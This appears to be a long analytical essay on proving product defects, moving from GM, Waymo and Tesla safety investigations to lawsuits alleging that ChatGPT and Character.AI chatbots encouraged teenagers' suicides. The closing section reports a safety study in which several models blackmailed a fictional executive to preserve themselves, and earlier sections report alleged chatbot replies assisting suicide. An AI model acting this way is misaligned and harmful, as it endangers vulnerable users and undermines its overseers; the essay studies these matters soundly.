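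GM had good reason to foresee overloading. One of its lawyers had told regulators that everybody knows trucks are sometimes overloaded. A plate on each truck gave a maximum total weight of 7,500 pounds, although the real limit with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700. A Chevrolet brochure showed one of the trucks carrying a camper and towing a boat, and about 50 of the 160 owners had told the dealer they wanted the truck for a camper. But the court did not expect GM to foresee owners loading a truck to 12,000 pounds, even if a few did.

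The government could hardly prove that no truck with a broken wheel had ever been grossly overloaded, so the court let it rely on a presumption. The government has to show a significant number of failures in a part designed to last as long as the vehicle, but it does not have to find an engineering fault. The manufacturer then has to prove that unforeseeable abuse caused the failures.

GM still won the right to a trial, because some of the government's own statements described very heavy loads, including one loaded truck that weighed 9,700 pounds. Government investigators had made no real effort to ask owners what they carried, so nobody could tell how many of the failures involved gross overloading. The 160 owners had an average of 2.7 broken wheels each. Either overloading or a bad batch of wheels could explain why failures were concentrated in particular trucks.

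### Why the court set no percentage

The court used "significant" to mean only that the number of failures is not trivial. It said that whether a number is significant depends on the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts and the part's importance to safe driving. It added that the failures "normally will not be a substantial percentage" of the parts produced.

A fixed percentage would set the same threshold for a wheel that collapses at speed as for a radio that stops working. The Act also requires the government to show that the defect creates an unreasonable risk, and when the danger is grave, courts have not readily accepted manufacturers' arguments that the risk is reasonable. In another *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, decided in 1977, GM said a steering part in its Cadillacs broke only in slow manoeuvres such as parking. The court found the risk unreasonable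 anyway, because the driver lost control whenever the part broke. The D.C. Circuit likewise rejected GM's argument that a carburettor defect linked to engine fires might not pose an unreasonable risk.

The disadvantage is that a manufacturer cannot know in advance how many failures will count as significant, and an agency can set the number after seeing the data. Comparison with similar parts limits the agency's discretion somewhat, as does the court's view that costs matter, since nobody can build a vehicle whose parts never fail.

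### Why 4,000 complaints about brakes were not enough

GM won *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (D.C. Circuit, 1988) even though the government had far more complaints than in the wheel case. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the Act, believed that the rear wheels of GM's 1980 X-cars locked too early during braking, which could make the cars spin. The agency said it had over 4,000 complaints of probable early lock-up. Twelve drivers testified in court, 41 more gave depositions, and the trial judge accepted that they had experienced the skids they described.

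But cars without a defect also skid, and 82.5 percent of the reported skids happened on wet, snowy or icy roads. The government had to show that the wheels locked earlier than they should have, which a driver cannot reliably judge. A wheel that breaks in two, by contrast, has clearly failed, whatever the driver expected.

A comparison with other cars could have made up for this, but it favoured GM. The two sides tested 302 X-cars, including 71 that owners had complained about, and 528 other cars. The X-cars' rear wheels were no more prone to lock than the other cars', and nobody could reproduce the reported skids in controlled conditions.

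The complaints were also a poor guide to how often the cars skidded. In January 1983, NHTSA gave television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, and about 53 million people saw it. NHTSA did not tell the networks that it had staged the skid on a slippery surface and had not allowed the driver to correct it. In the next two weeks, NHTSA and GM received more reports of skidding than in the previous three and a half years. Before the broadcast, they had received only 124 reports about the 611,651 cars in the versions that remained on the road after two recalls, a rate similar to that for models NHTSA had investigated and cleared.

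The film had the same flaw as a chatbot transcript published without the instructions that produced it. NHTSA later adopted a policy of disclosing its test methods when it releases such films.

The government may also have included too many cars in its case. It claimed that all 1980 X-cars were defective, but in GM's analysis, the complaint rate for cars with manual transmissions was nearly nine times the rate for automatics. A critical 1979 magazine article about the manual version may explain some of the gap. Still, the government might have done better with a case limited to the manual cars' original brakes. Similarly, someone accusing an AI model may do better to name only the version that misbehaves.

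The court said that complaints alone could sometimes be enough to make a case, but the loss seems to have made NHTSA more cautious. According to GAO, the auditing agency of the U.S. Congress, NHTSA closed one investigation because it had lost a federal appeal, apparently this one, and three others because they were similar.

### How Austin counted Waymo's violations

The manufacturer of a driverless car cannot blame the driver. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In Texas, vehicles must stop and remain stopped for a school bus displaying its stop signals.

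In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta passed a stopped school bus. The Austin school district then reviewed video from its own buses and found violations that none of its drivers had reported, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district told Waymo in a November 20 letter that it had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, the car passed the bus while a student was still in the road.

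The bus camera footage is much better evidence than the X-car complaints. The cameras record violations whether or not anybody complains, and a viewer can see that the stop arm is out. But the district published only the violations, not the number of times Waymo's cars waited correctly for a stopped bus, so nobody can calculate a violation rate.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on December 10, covers 3,067 vehicles and estimates that all of them had a defect that sometimes made them drive on after stopping for a school bus. Waymo's cars are designed not to block buses. After a software release dated August 20 changed how they predicted the movements of others, a stopped car would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way. Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and November 17. It linked 12 citations to the defect and reported no collisions.

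That explanation may not cover every violation. Waymo dates the first known event to September 22 and released the faulty software no earlier than August 20. Atlanta's schools have recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). If any of them happened before August 20, the cars must have had another problem.

### Whether the fix worked

When Waymo announced the recall, it said the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses, and it declined the district's request to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

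Five of the first 19 violations the district counted came after Waymo said, in a letter of November 5, that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the fix, since Waymo did not finish installing it until November 17. The later violations are clearer evidence. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 by mid-January, five more than in its letter eight weeks earlier.

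At the old rate of 1.5 a week, eight weeks would have produced about 12 violations. If violations occur at random, the chance of five or fewer would be only about 2 percent, which suggests that the fix helped. But if schools were closed for three of those weeks, the expected number is 7.5 and the chance is 24 percent. We can tell from the counts that the fix did not end the violations, but not whether it made them less frequent.

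One of the later violations had a different cause from the one in the recall report. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes it. On January 12, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

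By the reasoning of the wheel case, this still counts as a failure of Waymo's system, because the government does not have to identify a particular faulty part. But it is weak evidence that the November software change failed, since the car stopped and a person gave it the wrong answer. Five human drivers also passed illegally, which suggests that doing so is common. Waymo could therefore be right that its cars do it less often, but their violations would still be illegal.

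On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents in the agency's earlier investigation happened after November 17, 2025, and notes that the total is not public. Waymo replied that it has received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

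Both statements are weaker evidence than they seem. The cars ran the faulty software for less than three months, and almost a year passed between the fix and the new query. Depending on when NHTSA stopped counting, most incidents could have come after the fix even if the weekly rate had halved. Waymo counted citations in its reply, but a car can pass a bus without getting one. Waymo found the first event in its recall report through its own monitoring, and that event did not lead to a citation.

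Neither agency has reached a conclusion. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March 2026. NHTSA will use its query to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

### Tesla's red lights

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but in privately owned cars the driver must supervise it. On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into reports that cars using FSD had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. It listed 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Of these incidents, 44 came from owners' complaints and the other 14 from crash reports and the media. The media reports include test drives by journalists at MotorTrend, Business Insider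 and Forbes.

The investigation covers 2,882,566 vehicles, essentially every Tesla with the software. There was one reported incident for about every 50,000 vehicles, but this is not a failure rate, because some owners may rarely use FSD and many whose cars run a red light without crashing will never report it. Calculating the failure rate would require the number of miles driven with FSD engaged or, better still, the number of red lights the cars approached.

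The most persuasive incidents are those in which several Teslas ran red lights at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, a problem Tesla says it has addressed, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Opens Safety Probe Into 2.9 Million Teslas*. When the same error recurs at the same lights, the software is a more likely cause than the individual drivers. But the intersection's layout may be unusual, so these incidents are weaker evidence of a general tendency to run red lights.

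A manufacturer can foresee that people will pay less attention when software does most of the driving. The wheel case suggests that this would be a reply if Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have braked. Many of the drivers also told regulators that the car had given no warning, according to PBS's *U.S. opens Tesla probe after more crashes*.

In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information so it could assess how well FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). Tesla on Trial, a website that tracks cases against the company, lists the investigation as pending.

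Since then, reporters have identified several fatal crashes with Tesla's software engaged. In September 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reported on a death in New Jersey in which the company's own data showed that driver assistance was on. Two months later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more cases from partly redacted federal records. These deaths cannot simply be added to the 58 incidents, because the reports do not establish whether the cars were using FSD or Autopilot, a different driver-assistance product that the investigation doesn't cover.

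NHTSA is also considering a petition alleging that Tesla's own robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles, and the petitioner supplied three videos. The videos could justify testing the robotaxis, but they cannot show how often the robotaxis speed.

### What carries over to a language model

Reported failures per vehicle differ enormously across these cases.

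| Case | Reported failures | Who supplied the evidence | Vehicles | Failures per 100,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM truck wheels | 436 broken wheels | Owners, in sworn statements | About 200,000 | 218 |
| GM X-car brakes, before the broadcast | 124 complaints | Drivers | 611,651 | 20 |
| Waymo, before the fix | 12 citations | Waymo, in its recall report | 3,067 | 391 |
| Tesla's FSD, when NHTSA opened its investigation | 58 incidents | Owners, crash reports and journalists | 2,882,566 | 2 |

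The last column is not a fair basis for ranking the products, because the trucks had been on the road for years and the faulty Waymo software for less than three months, and a robotaxi spends far more of the day driving than a private car. The figures also depend on how closely anyone was watching. Investigators of a language model can get better figures because they can easily send it thousands of prompts and count every failure and success. A regulator would therefore have much less excuse than NHTSA for relying only on complaints about a chatbot.

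Foreseeable misuse should count for language models too. People rephrase a request after a refusal, lie about their age and ignore the terms of service. Tests of ordinary use should include such behaviour in realistic proportions, especially if the developer's advertising encourages it, as Chevrolet's brochure encouraged campers. A prompt containing a news article's headline and first sentence would be foreseeable, while hundreds of specially designed attacks on one article look more like the 12,000-pound load. But an attack that at first only an expert could devise can become foreseeable once anyone can copy it from a website.

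Gross abuse does not apply as an excuse to every prohibited behaviour. Truck owners were not trying to break their wheels, but some users do try to get dangerous instructions from a model. If a rule exists to stop people from getting help with a weapon, the developer can't defend itself by saying that the user meant harm.

Severity should affect the threshold as it does for vehicles. One politically slanted answer in 100,000 conversations might be tolerable, but one answer that encourages a suicide would not be. Ruling out such rare failures through testing takes an enormous number of prompts, so when the harm is grave, a few confirmed cases may have to be enough for the regulator to act. The regulator should set the threshold before testing, although the wheel decision does not require this.

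Failures after a claimed fix are unusually informative because the developer has already described the behaviour and said when it stopped, which leaves an accuser less room to redefine the violation after seeing the results. One repeat of the same failure in an updated system disproves a claim that the problem is gone. If the developer claims only an improvement, testers need failure rates from before and after the fix on comparable prompts. The remote assistant's mistake in Austin shows why they should also check whether the new failure has the same cause.

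An accuser shouldn't have to explain why a model misbehaves, since even its developer often can't. But this rule works best when the violation is obvious. A long copied passage is as easy to recognise as a broken wheel, because anyone can compare it with the original. An answer that seems biased is harder to judge, like a skid, and usually has to be compared with other models' answers or with answers about another group.

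The presumption against the manufacturer comes from the Safety Act, which covers only motor vehicles and their equipment, so it does not automatically apply to chatbots. Courts apply other rules about defects in injury suits over chatbots. There is still a good argument for adopting the presumption, because a chatbot's developer usually has the conversation logs that would show gross abuse, whereas GM had no record of what its customers had loaded onto their trucks.

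Counting failures per vehicle does not suit AI models either. Each of the 810,000 truck wheels was a separate object that might have its own flaw, whereas Waymo's 3,067 cars all ran the same faulty software, and millions of people can use the same language model. More copies give the model more opportunities to fail, but the finding is about a single system. Its failure rate should be per relevant situation, such as each encounter with a school bus or each request for an article.

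## How lawsuits try to prove that a chatbot is defective

A family suing over a death must prove that a defect in the product caused that death, but a low failure rate among other users does not defeat their claim. A regulator that orders a vehicle recall, by contrast, has to show a problem across a whole fleet without having to prove that it caused any particular crash.

Many families have brought such suits against chatbot companies. In February 2026 the Superior Court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that private plaintiffs filed four more suits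 on October 14, the same day that eight state attorneys general sued.

### What counts as a defect

American product liability is mostly state law, and judges often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary by the American Law Institute. Under section 2, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and omitting that design made the product "not reasonably safe". It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and omitting them made the product not reasonably safe.

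A cracked bottle has a manufacturing defect because it differs from the sound bottles made to the same design. Chatbots fit this category badly, since everyone who uses a version gets the same software. A family could argue that the developer never intended its chatbot to encourage suicide, so an answer that encouraged it departed from the design. But random variation between answers is part of the design. Plaintiffs have concentrated on claims of defective design and inadequate warnings.

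Courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectation test, they ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, they weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm against the benefits of the design, and consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost.

California accepts either the risk-benefit test or the consumer-expectation test. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the state's supreme court limited the consumer-expectation test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe the product should be. OpenAI could argue that nobody has such experience with chatbots.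 Florida's supreme court, in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), declined to require proof of an alternative design. Neither state therefore requires such proof, though it helps a plaintiff.

Plaintiffs often don't need a violation rate under the consumer-expectation test. Even without knowing how often a homework helper discusses methods of suicide with a 16-year-old, jurors can decide whether parents would expect it to do so. A missing safety feature has no rate to measure, because it is missing for every user.

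Rates matter more under the risk-utility test. A chatbot that ended every conversation about suicide would never coach anyone to attempt it, but it would also turn away people who might have been persuaded to get help. To compare that design properly with the chatbot's actual design, an expert would need to know how often each leads to harmful conversations and to helpful ones.

Section 3 of the Restatement sometimes lets a jury infer a defect without identifying it. The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and it must not have resulted solely from other causes. If a new car's brakes fail on its first drive, the owner does not have to find the broken part. This rule is hard to apply to suicide because most suicides have nothing to do with a defective product. A family would do better to point to specific design choices, as the plaintiffs in both leading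 cases have.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out her allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). She alleges that Sewell mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, one of which professed love for him and asked him not to take an interest in other women. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team, and a therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 he told the character that he could come home to her right away. The chatbot asked him to, and moments later he shot himself.

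That last exchange doesn't mention suicide, and it seems sinister only in light of months of earlier messages. A grader who saw only that exchange would probably not count the reply as a violation, and a test made of single prompts would be unlikely to include anything like it.

The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's output was protected speech and that the app was a service, not a product. In May 2025 the court let most of the claims proceed. It declined at that stage to hold that the output was speech. It treated the app as a product only where the claims arose from defects in the app, not from "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and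 Safety 2026* (2026), courts had already focused on design in social media cases, and this decision extended that approach to a chatbot.

The distinction makes some facts easy to prove. Anyone can find out whether an app has an age check, without testing thousands of prompts. The distinction is harder to apply to behaviour that a model learns in training. If developers train a chatbot to be affectionate, its affection is a design choice, but users encounter it only as words.

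Proving that a feature was missing does not prove that it would have helped. Until August 2024, app stores rated Character.AI as suitable for children aged 12 and over, so an age check that enforced the rating would have let Sewell in. An age check could have protected him only if the app had excluded teenagers or treated them differently from adults.

The warning claim depended on what Sewell's mother, Garcia, would have done, as well as on the product. She said that she would have kept him off the app if she had known its dangers, and the court accepted this for the time being. At trial, the companies could have argued that the lack of a warning did not cause the harm under Florida law because she would not have read one.

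The court assumed Garcia's allegations were true, so it made no finding about how Character.AI behaves. The parties settled before the court ruled on the merits, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq.

### Adam Raine's chats

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents allege in their amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, offered to draft a suicide note and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led his family to intervene. If the chat transcripts are accurate, they prove that ChatGPT did these things.

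The parents also use statistics from the logs. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's automated moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Tech Policy Press reports that the system assigned 181 of them a confidence above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent.

The count of 1,275 times ChatGPT mentioned suicide is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would include every time ChatGPT named a suicide prevention line. It therefore mixes encouragement with attempts to help. To produce a useful count, people would need to read each reply and judge whether it discouraged suicide, was neutral or assisted it.

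The flags are better evidence because they show what OpenAI could detect at the time. It was technically possible to interrupt the conversation or alert someone after a flag, but it is hard to decide where to set the threshold. A system that acted only above 90 percent confidence would have stepped in up to 23 times with Adam. Lowering the threshold to 50 percent would have raised that to as many as 181 times, but it would also produce more false alarms among millions of other users. The system also missed what may have been the most important message. According to Courthouse News, the parents say it assigned a self-harm risk of 0 percent to the last photograph Adam sent, which showed the means he was about to use.

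The complaint cites OpenAI's own past practice as an alternative design. It says that ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm in 2022. In May 2024, days before releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI told the model to give users who brought up self-harm space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, according to the complaint, OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. A company can hardly call a rule infeasible after having followed it, though it can argue that the rule was worse for users. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, describes similar proposals in a suit over the death of Zane Shamblin, including ending conversations about self-harm and escalating crises more reliably.

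The complaint also says that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, after the February change, and that his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. If "a few dozen" means about 30, his total use also rose about tenfold, so the share of messages about self-harm barely changed. The timing is weak evidence that the new instructions were responsible, since his condition might have worsened anyway. Because the change affected other users on the same date, OpenAI's logs could provide much better evidence by showing whether use also jumped among other teenagers who had talked about suicide.

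OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the company, a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause the death, and Adam had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts years before he used it. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according to OpenAI, Adam described reaching out to people in his life. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's lawyers say he disguised his intentions to get past warnings and his parents quoted only selected excerpts. The company filed the full transcripts under seal.

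Cherry-picking is easier to correct here than in the dispute over ChatGPT's copying of news articles, because the court has the full chat history. A jury could see every referral and everything that came after it. The number of referrals is weak evidence by itself. If all 377 flagged messages were Adam's and 100 referrals each answered a different one, about a quarter of those messages got a referral. Even 100 referrals would not change whether the chatbot later gave him harmful help.

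Teenagers can foreseeably get past a warning by saying they are writing a story, so the disguise argument may not excuse OpenAI either. The argument is stronger for replies to messages that seemed innocent when Adam sent them than for replies to messages that OpenAI's own system had flagged.

Causation may decide the case. If the parents prove that the design caused Adam's death, OpenAI would have to justify the design under *Barker*. As of January, the court had not resolved duty, defect or causation, according to *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons, 2026). *Raine* is now part of the coordinated proceeding, where Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

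### When other people's conversations count

Plaintiffs in product cases often offer evidence of other accidents. Courts generally admit it only if those accidents are substantially similar to the plaintiff's. In *Four Corners Helicopters v. Turbomeca* (1992), a case about a loose screw in an engine, a federal appeals court said that the required degree of similarity depends on what the evidence is used to prove. It is high when the plaintiff uses other accidents to prove that the product is dangerous, and lower when the plaintiff uses them only to show that the manufacturer knew of a possible problem.

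Engines are similar if they have the same part and it fails in the same way. Conversations have no obvious equivalent, and courts have not settled on one. A reasonable test would require the same model version and standing instructions, a similar user, a conversation of similar length and the same kind of harmful reply. Length matters because OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A single question and answer would therefore be a poor match for months of chats, even on the same subject.

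Lawyers can make almost any two conversations seem similar by describing them vaguely enough. For example, a chatbot that agreed with one user's belief in a conspiracy and another user's wish to die was too agreeable both times, but the first conversation doesn't show that the chatbot tends to assist suicide. If the alleged defect is "excessive agreement", the plaintiffs should define it precisely enough for a stranger to sort transcripts with the definition, and then apply the same definition to conversations that ended well.

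According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, the court found that the cases share questions of law and fact. That is a reason to prepare the cases for trial together, but the coordination order does not settle whether each jury will hear about all the other plaintiffs or only some.

Timing matters when other deaths are used to show what a company knew. A death in the summer of 2025 cannot show what OpenAI knew that April. Sewell died more than a year before Adam, and his mother sued in 2024, so her suit could help show that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger. It is much weaker evidence of a defect in ChatGPT because it concerns another company's chatbot.

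The number of lawsuits, like the number of complaints about a car, does not establish how often the product fails, especially since lawyers choose the strongest cases.

### Whether the chatbot caused this death

In cases about drugs and chemicals, courts separate general causation, whether a product can cause a type of harm, from specific causation, whether it caused the plaintiff's harm. Similarly, even conclusive proof that ChatGPT gives suicidal teenagers dangerous answers would not show that such answers caused Adam Raine's death.

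Epidemiologists often express general causation as a relative risk, *RR*, the rate of harm among people exposed to something divided by the rate among similar people who were not. Under simple assumptions, the probability that the exposure caused a given exposed person's harm is:

(*RR* − 1) / *RR*

If chatbot use raised the risk of suicide by half, the relative risk (*RR*) would be 1.5, and the probability that chatbot use caused a particular user's suicide would be one in three. That probability passes 50 percent, the usual civil standard, only when *RR* exceeds 2. Some courts have therefore required plaintiffs without better evidence about the individual case to show that exposure at least doubles the risk.

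Nobody has a sound estimate of this number for chatbots. Lonely and distressed people may use chatbots more, so users could have a higher suicide rate even if chatbots prevented some deaths. In October 2025, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of them, about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At the world average of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, some 72,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would have talked to it on the day they died.

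A family can do without a relative risk if its evidence about the individual case is strong enough, and chat logs are unusually strong evidence of this kind. Adam's logs record what he asked, what ChatGPT answered and sometimes what he did next, whereas a person exposed to a chemical has no record of what it did inside the body. If he followed specific advice that he did not have before, the link between the advice and how he died is fairly direct. It is harder to establish whether he would have died anyway, by another method or on another day. His history of suicidal thoughts supports OpenAI's argument that he might have, but it also made him the kind of user that safeguards are meant to protect.

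Under California law, it is usually enough that the product was a substantial factor in the harm, and it doesn't have to be the only cause. With some exceptions, courts have traditionally treated suicide as a separate act that breaks the causal chain. In *Garcia*, the court held that the companies had a duty of care if, as alleged, they released a product that created a foreseeable risk they could control.

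State governments can avoid much of this problem. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Such a claim can be misleading even if nobody can trace a particular death to ChatGPT. But violation rates matter more in these cases, because calling a product safe is a claim about how it behaves for users in general.

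### Researchers posing as teenagers

Campaign groups have tried to collect evidence of how chatbots behave in general, which individual chats don't provide. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate created three fictional 13-year-olds with interests in self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Its researchers wrote 60 prompts on these subjects, collected 1,200 responses from ChatGPT and classified 53 percent as harmful.

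This test is better than a list of shocking transcripts because it has a denominator. But with only 60 prompts, the margin of error could be from about 3 points, if the responses were independent, to about 13, if every answer to a given prompt got the same verdict.

The more serious limit is that the researchers wrote the prompts to seek harmful answers, so the 53 percent figure applies to those requests and not to what a typical 13-year-old receives. The group that campaigns against such content also judged the responses, and the researchers did not compare the results with those for adult personas or rival chatbots. A careful replication would use graders who did not know which product they were judging, and would report how often they agreed.

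The results could still help a plaintiff. They show that a child could get dangerous answers without technical skill, which bears on whether the harm was foreseeable. The 47 percent of answers that were harmless may also help. If the same prompt sometimes led to a safe answer, the model was able to give one, which makes a safer design look more feasible.

ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative tested Character.AI in 2025. Adults using accounts registered to children talked to its characters for 50 hours and logged 669 harmful interactions, an average of one every four and a half minutes. The most common category was grooming and sexual exploitation, with 296 instances.

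These conversations resembled Sewell's more than single prompts do, because the testers kept up a relationship with a character. But the groups measured incidents over time, which gives a court little evidence of how many of the chatbot's replies were acceptable. A tester who steers the conversation towards harmful topics will find incidents faster than one who chats about homework, and a single conversation can supply dozens of them. To measure how often conversations produce incidents, the groups would have needed to fix the characters, opening messages and rules for replying in advance, and count conversations instead of incidents.

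Neither test shows what caused a particular death or how an earlier version behaved. *Fake Friend* appeared in August 2025, four months after Adam died.

### Who holds the evidence

A family that has every message its child exchanged with a chatbot may still lack most of the evidence it needs to prove a design defect. The developer holds other users' conversations, the history of the model's instructions and its own safety tests. It may also have retired the version the child used.

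Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe a "Catch-22" in which a plaintiff has to justify a request for evidence but often cannot do so without first seeing some of that evidence. The defendant can reply that the request is speculative, or that trade secrets, users' privacy or cost rule it out. Plaintiffs formally bear the same burden of proof as in any other civil case, but in practice it is heavier. Developers hold the models, data, documents and logs, and Cen and colleagues stress that developers also have more expertise, computing power and software tools, so access to a model is of little use to a family that cannot afford to test it.

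In criminal cases, courts refused to order disclosure of the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples, in 21 of 24 proceedings where defendants sought it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court granted access after the defence pointed to problems in a different DNA program. Experts had found those problems only because another court had ordered disclosure of that program's code. Evidence that one family obtains in the coordinated ChatGPT cases could similarly help the others.

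Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for judges. A request goes forward only if the plaintiff cannot prove the claim with what they have but could prove it with the defendant's access. The judge then compares the request with a baseline, the least access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim, and favours it if:

(benefit of requested access) / (risk of requested access) ≥ (benefit of baseline access) / (risk of baseline access)

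Finally, the defendant may offer a substitute that serves the same purpose with less risk. Suppose the baseline is permission to send prompts to the old model, and a judge gives it a benefit of 10 and a risk of 2, for a ratio of 5. A request for anonymised conversations with a benefit of 30 and a risk of 5 has a ratio of 6, so it passes because it is above the baseline. A request for the whole model with a benefit of 40 and a risk of 20 has a ratio of 2, so it fails.

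The numbers would be largely guesswork. Cen and colleagues measure benefit by what the plaintiff would have to spend to get equivalent access independently. Anything expensive to reproduce, including a whole model, would score very high even if it added little to the plaintiff's case. The idea of substitutes is more useful. For example, in *Raine*, OpenAI could keep the model on its own machines and let the parents' experts replay Adam's messages under both the 2022 and 2024 instructions. This would test the proposed alternative design directly, but only up to the first reply that differed from the original, because Adam's later messages responded to what ChatGPT had told him.

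American law already has some ways to help a plaintiff who cannot get evidence. In an earlier draft of the paper, Cen and colleagues mention rules that let a court infer fault from the event itself when the defendant is better placed to explain it, and penalties for losing evidence. The news publishers are seeking such penalties against OpenAI.

### The new European rules

The European Union has gone further in Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as death and physical injury. A claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, given its foreseeable use and the needs of its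 intended users.

A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. This largely solves the Catch-22, because a family could use its own chat logs to show that its claim is plausible. The defendant can rebut the presumption, but would usually have to produce evidence to do so.

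Courts must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The second rule resembles section 3 of the Restatement and raises the same difficulty. Producing gibberish is an obvious malfunction, but a chatbot that fluently agrees with a suicidal user may be working much as its developer designed it.

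Another presumption seems better suited to chatbots. A court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. If a family replayed realistic conversations and found that the model gave dangerous replies in 30 percent of them, compared with 2 percent for a rival model, that would be good evidence that a defect is likely. Nobody would have to explain how the model works internally. The rates would help less with the causal link, which depends on what happened to one person.

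Developers can still make some of the American arguments under the directive. Its preamble excludes information, such as the content of media files and e-books, from the definition of a product, so developers may argue, as Character.AI did, that the harm came from words rather than software. The new rules also do not apply to products already on the market, though a substantially modified product can count as new. European courts will therefore have to decide which updates to a chatbot are substantial.

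## What the blackmail experiments show about model behaviour

Safety researchers try to find dangerous behaviour before it hurts anyone by inventing situations in which a model could do harm and recording what it does. In June 2025 Anthropic published the best-known study of this kind, *Agentic Misalignment*. The title refers to AI systems acting against the organisations that use them in order to preserve themselves or pursue a goal. Several leading models blackmailed a fictional executive in most runs. Researchers still disagree about what this implies for behaviour outside the experiment.

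### Sixteen models and an executive's affair

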